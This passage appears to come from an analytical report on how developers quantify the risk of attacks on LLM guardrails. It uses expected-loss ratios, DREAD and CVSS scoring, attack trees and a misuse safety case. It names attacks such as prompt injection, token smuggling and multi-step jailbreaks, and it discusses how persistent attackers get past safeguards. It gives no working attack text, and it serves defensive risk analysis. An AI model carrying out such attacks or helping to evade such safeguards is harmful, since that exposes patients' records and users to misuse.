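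Li and colleagues measured how often the whole system gave an unsafe answer, so a developer can use those rates directly instead of guessing *s*. The break-even ratios between the two guardrails then depend on the model behind them:

| Model behind the guardrail | Unsafe answers with OpenAI's model | Unsafe answers with Llama Guard | Break-even ratio, 1% attacks | Break-even ratio, 0.1% attacks |
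|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 34.0% | 0.1% | 21 | 212 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.9% | 0.1% | 31 | 315 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.1% | 475 | 4,800 |

The ratios are highest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it refuses most of the harmful queries itself. The figure of 475 comes from a difference of about 17 answers out of 1,100, so allowing for chance, the ratio could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,000.

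The formula also treats each request as a separate event, but a persistent attacker will try again after being blocked. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 76% chance of getting past Llama Guard at least once and would almost certainly get past OpenAI's model. Llama Guard's advantage would shrink from 53 percentage points per attempt to 24 per attacker. When attackers persist, the developer should calculate losses per attacker and per user instead of per request.

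### Choosing a threshold

The same calculation can set the threshold of a single guardrail. Take the improved guardrail from the invented example with bell curves. If 1% of requests are attacks, the expected losses per 1,000 requests, counted in wrongful blocks, are:

| False positive rate | Miss rate | Loss if *H*/*C* is 20 | Loss if *H*/*C* is 50 | Loss if *H*/*C* is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
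| 10% | 4% | 107 | 119 | **179** |
| 5% | 9% | 68 | **95** | 230 |
| 1% | 25% | **60** | 135 | 510 |

Each ratio has a different best setting, shown in bold. The weight λ in Pfister and colleagues' D-SEC model does a similar job.

If a guardrail's score reliably estimates the probability *p* that a request is an attack, the rule is simpler. Blocking is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a successful attack is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the guardrail should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. Few guardrails produce scores that reliable, so developers usually have to compare thresholds on test data.

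### Expert scores for educational models

Many risk assessments use no error rates. Experts instead rate each attack on fixed scales and combine the ratings into a score. Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, did this for 50 kinds of attack on language models in schools and universities. They used DREAD, a scheme named after its five criteria:

- damage
- reproducibility, or how easily an attacker can repeat the attack
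- exploitability, or how little skill it takes
- affected users
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can find the weakness

The team scored each attack from 0 to 10 on every criterion, in steps of 2.5, and averaged the scores. Four attacks were rated critical, 32 high, 14 medium and none low. The critical attacks, which all scored 9, were adversarial prompts, direct injection, token smuggling (which disguises forbidden words) and multi-step jailbreaks.

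Zahid and colleagues call their ratings subjective and expect other experts to give different ones. Small disagreements can change an attack's risk level, because moving one rating by one step changes the average by 0.5, and an attack with an average of 8.5 is high instead of critical. Under the scale, an attack that takes several steps appears to warrant a reproducibility rating of 7.5, but the team gave the multi-step jailbreak a 10. With 7.5, it would no longer be critical.

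Averaging also gives ease more weight than harm, because three of the five criteria describe how easy an attack is. An easy attack that did no damage and affected nobody would still score 6 (medium), even though it would add nothing to an expected loss.

The paper's worked example contains an arithmetic error. Ransomware, which locks an institution's data until it pays, scores 7. Zahid and colleagues write that raising its reproducibility rating from 5 to 10 would bring the score to 9.5 and make the threat critical, but the score is an average and would rise only to 8.

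Zahid and colleagues didn't compare the scores with incidents or with test attacks, although they suggest simulating attacks on tools such as Moodle in future. A single score for a whole sector can hide differences between systems. Direct injection has a DREAD score of 9 for education, but in the tests of automatic graders described earlier, its success rate depended heavily on the grading model.

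### Scores for a healthcare assistant

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) start from the attacker's goals. Their example is an assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and uses outside services such as a translator. The attacker may want to interfere with treatment, leak records or make the system unavailable. For each goal, they draw an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the goal into the steps that could lead to it.

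They then rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, and multiply the two. Likelihood depends on how much medical knowledge and technical skill the easiest route requires. The paper gives detailed results only for interference with treatment:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
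| Unauthorized procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Mixing up two patients' information | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Multiplying makes more sense than averaging, but the numbers are still ranks, not probabilities or amounts of harm. A likelihood of 4 means known techniques exist, not that the attack is twice as common as one rated 2. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1). Because only the easiest route counts, a system with five easy routes scores no worse than a system with one. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave review by healthcare and security experts to future work.

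Their second paper uses more outside data. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, add defences to the trees and replace the likelihood ratings with scores from CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. The method has four steps:

1. For each attack step, find a similar flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and take over its ratings.
2. Calculate the step's exploitability as 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*. The four factors are fixed numbers for the access the attacker needs, the complexity of the attack, the privileges required and whether a legitimate user has to do something.
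3. Combine the steps. If any one of several steps will do, use the highest exploitability. If the attacker needs all of them, use the lowest.
4. Add a number for the impact of reaching the goal, and round up to one decimal place.

For prompt injection that interferes with treatment, the easiest first step is to take over a user's computer, which has an exploitability score of 3.89. Injecting the text also scores 3.89, so the whole route does too. Adding 3.60 for impact gives 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

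Thirteen of the 15 main routes across the three goals also score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the attacks work over a network without special access and that they gave each goal the same impact. They recommend using the scores mainly to compare defences, and the trees to find where to put them. For prompt injection, the comparison looks like this:

| Controls added | Exploitability | Final score | Cost level |
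|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protection of users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protection of all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Cleaning up input and separating it from instructions | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protection of all five ways in, plus human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

These reductions are assumed rather than tested. For example, cleaning up the input raises the attack's complexity from low to high, whether the cleaning stops 1% of injections or 99%. Human approval lowers the score for the injection step no matter how carefully people read the requests, although professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. User burden is only one part of a cost level from 1 to 4, so nobody could calculate a break-even ratio from it.

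Adding human approval to the protected system doesn't change the risk estimate, because the rules for combining steps count only how easy the hardest step is to exploit. Two independent layers stop more attacks than either one alone, so the estimate can miss the benefit of a second layer. Nagaraja and Bahsi still regard this effect as useful because it discourages paying twice for the same reduction.

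Another rule treats the injection step as highly complex if at least half of the ways in are highly complex. The prompt injection route has four simple ways in and one complex one. Adding three complex ways in would lower the route's score from 7.5 to 5.9, even though an attacker could still use a simple one.

Nagaraja and Bahsi do not report comparing these scores with attack tests or incidents. A tree is still useful before there is a system to test, because it may reveal a route of attack that nobody had thought to measure. Once the system exists, the developer can replace the scores with measured attack success rates.

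### From testers' effort to annual risk

A safety case is meant to connect test results to a decision about whether to release a system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument can be that the model isn't capable of causing a particular harm, or that it is capable but the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

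Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a case of the second kind for an imaginary AI assistant. The attacker they consider is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument goes as follows:

1. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need the assistant to answer.
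2. Paid testers try to get answers from the guarded assistant. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this time to the testers' results.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does.
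5. The developer calculates the annual risk with the guarded assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant.
6. If the difference is below a ceiling set beforehand, the developer can release the assistant. Testing continues after release, and the developer has a month to respond if the estimate starts to approach the ceiling.

The calculation in step 5 is

annual risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

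Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *w*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist. Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) by using up the attacker's time. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per week and needs *E*(*r*) extra weeks to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

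As an invented example, suppose that every week of useful work with the assistant takes two more weeks of evading safeguards. After 12 weeks, an attacker has got only as far as they would have in four weeks without safeguards:

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Chance of success, no assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
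| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 36 weeks | 20% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Average | – | 0.285% | 1.85% | 0.6% |

With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the annual risk is $28.5 million without an assistant, $185 million with an unguarded one and $60 million with a guarded one. The guarded assistant therefore adds $31.5 million a year. If the ceiling on added risk is $50 million a year, the developer can release it.

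(The paper's printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant. This looks like a misprint, because the definitions call for the curve without one.)

### The weakest assumptions in the safety case

The testers' times are measurements, but most of the other numbers are expert guesses. In the example, 20 attempts a year instead of 10 would raise the added risk to $63 million, too high for the developer to release the assistant. No experiment with the safeguards could show which number is right. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

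They also list six assumptions behind the calculation and acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. Three seem especially doubtful:

- The number of attempts stays fixed. In reality, a capable assistant or a widely shared jailbreak could encourage more people to try.
- Attempts are independent. But one published jailbreak could help every attacker at once.
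- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. A sensible attacker would drop requests that get blocked and look up those answers elsewhere.

The testers must also be at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with proven skill and paying them well for successes. Even so, a small team may miss something that one of millions of users finds, and an attacker who buys a working method needs almost no time to use it.

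Continued testing is meant to deal with this problem. In a simulation with example numbers, Clymer and colleagues let a universal jailbreak suddenly defeat all the safeguards. The risk took three months to pass the ceiling because attackers still needed time to finish the rest of the work, so responding within one month was fast enough. They say the approach doesn't suit harms that an attacker can cause within days or with only a few requests. It would therefore be a poor fit for a prompt injection that makes a hospital assistant send out patient records.

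The calculation leaves out the effect on legitimate users. Clymer and colleagues recognize that very cautious estimates could burden companies unnecessarily, but a developer also needs the false positive rate to see the burden on users.

### Rare catastrophes

One objection to expected loss is that it becomes useless when an attack might, very rarely, cause a catastrophe. Suppose a wrongful block costs $1 and a missed attack has a tiny chance of causing $10 billion of damage. That chance adds $10 to the average cost of a missed attack if it is one in a billion, and $1,000 if it is one in ten million. With attacks at 0.1% of requests, OpenAI's moderation model in the earlier example has the lower expected loss in the first case, and Llama Guard does in the second. By the rule of three, ruling out a chance above one in a billion would take about three billion missed attacks without a catastrophe.

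The objection is also moral, because expected loss treats a catastrophe as equal to a large enough number of small annoyances. A company may be able to absorb a million losses of $1,000 spread over many years, but not a single loss of $1 billion, and people who die in a catastrophe gain nothing from the time other users saved.

One reply is to set a fixed ceiling on catastrophic risk first, as in the safety case, and use expected loss only to choose among the settings below it. Suppose the ceiling is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, and settings with false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% have estimated upper bounds on that chance of 1 in 500, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 8,000, respectively. The developer rules out the first setting and compares the other two by their ordinary losses. The ceiling has to cover the whole service for a year, because a tiny risk per request can become a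 large one over billions of requests.

This answers the moral objection better than the practical one. The developer no longer has to decide how many wrongful blocks are as bad as a catastrophe, but still has to use the same uncertain estimates to show that the risk is below the ceiling. Someone also has to choose the ceiling. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer turns the risk levels in its own safety policy into numbers, so a company could set itself a ceiling that is easy to meet.

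A ceiling works best when the developer can limit the damage without estimating a probability, for example by restricting a hospital assistant to one patient's record. If the developer can't limit the damage or show that the risk is below the ceiling, the developer's only remaining option is to remove the dangerous function. For frequent and limited harms, such as students getting homework solutions, expected loss works well enough without a ceiling.

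### What a report of error rates must state

Readers can put a published error rate into any of these calculations only if they know how the testers produced it. A usable report states:

- **Attacker effort.** How many people attacked the system, for how long and with how many attempts, and whether they could revise an attack after seeing the response.
- **Benign population.** Whose legitimate requests the testers used, with separate rates for groups likely to trigger the control. Results can vary greatly between sets of questions that sound similar. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of language models rated 13.4% of one medical model's answers to exam-style cases as critically harmful, but only 2.9% of its answers to PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.
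- **Denominator.** Whether a rate is per request, session, user or attacker, and whether it includes partial answers and fallbacks.
- **Intervals.** The counts behind each percentage and the range they support. OpenAI's moderation model blocked 2 of 1,000 legitimate questions, so its true rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.7%.
- **Severity.** How much harm the successful attacks could do, and who judged it. On MedHarm, Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of all queries but to 75.5% of those about chemical and biological weapons, which accounted for about 83 of its 96 unsafe answers. The judge matters too: one model on the *No-Harm-Jury* panel rated social harm about twice as high as the panel's average.
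- **Model version and date.** Which model, guardrail, threshold and system prompt the testers used, and when.

In an invented example of a report, five paid testers spent 200 hours from 1 to 14 September 2026 attacking version 3.2 of a hospital assistant at its default threshold. They revised their attacks after each response. They succeeded in 2 of 40 scenarios, or 5% (95% interval 1% to 17%), and each success exposed one patient's record. The filter wrongly blocked 12 of 3,000 questions from staff, or 0.4% (0.2% to 0.7%). Nine of the 12 came from palliative care staff, who asked only 150 of the questions, so their false positive rate was 6%.
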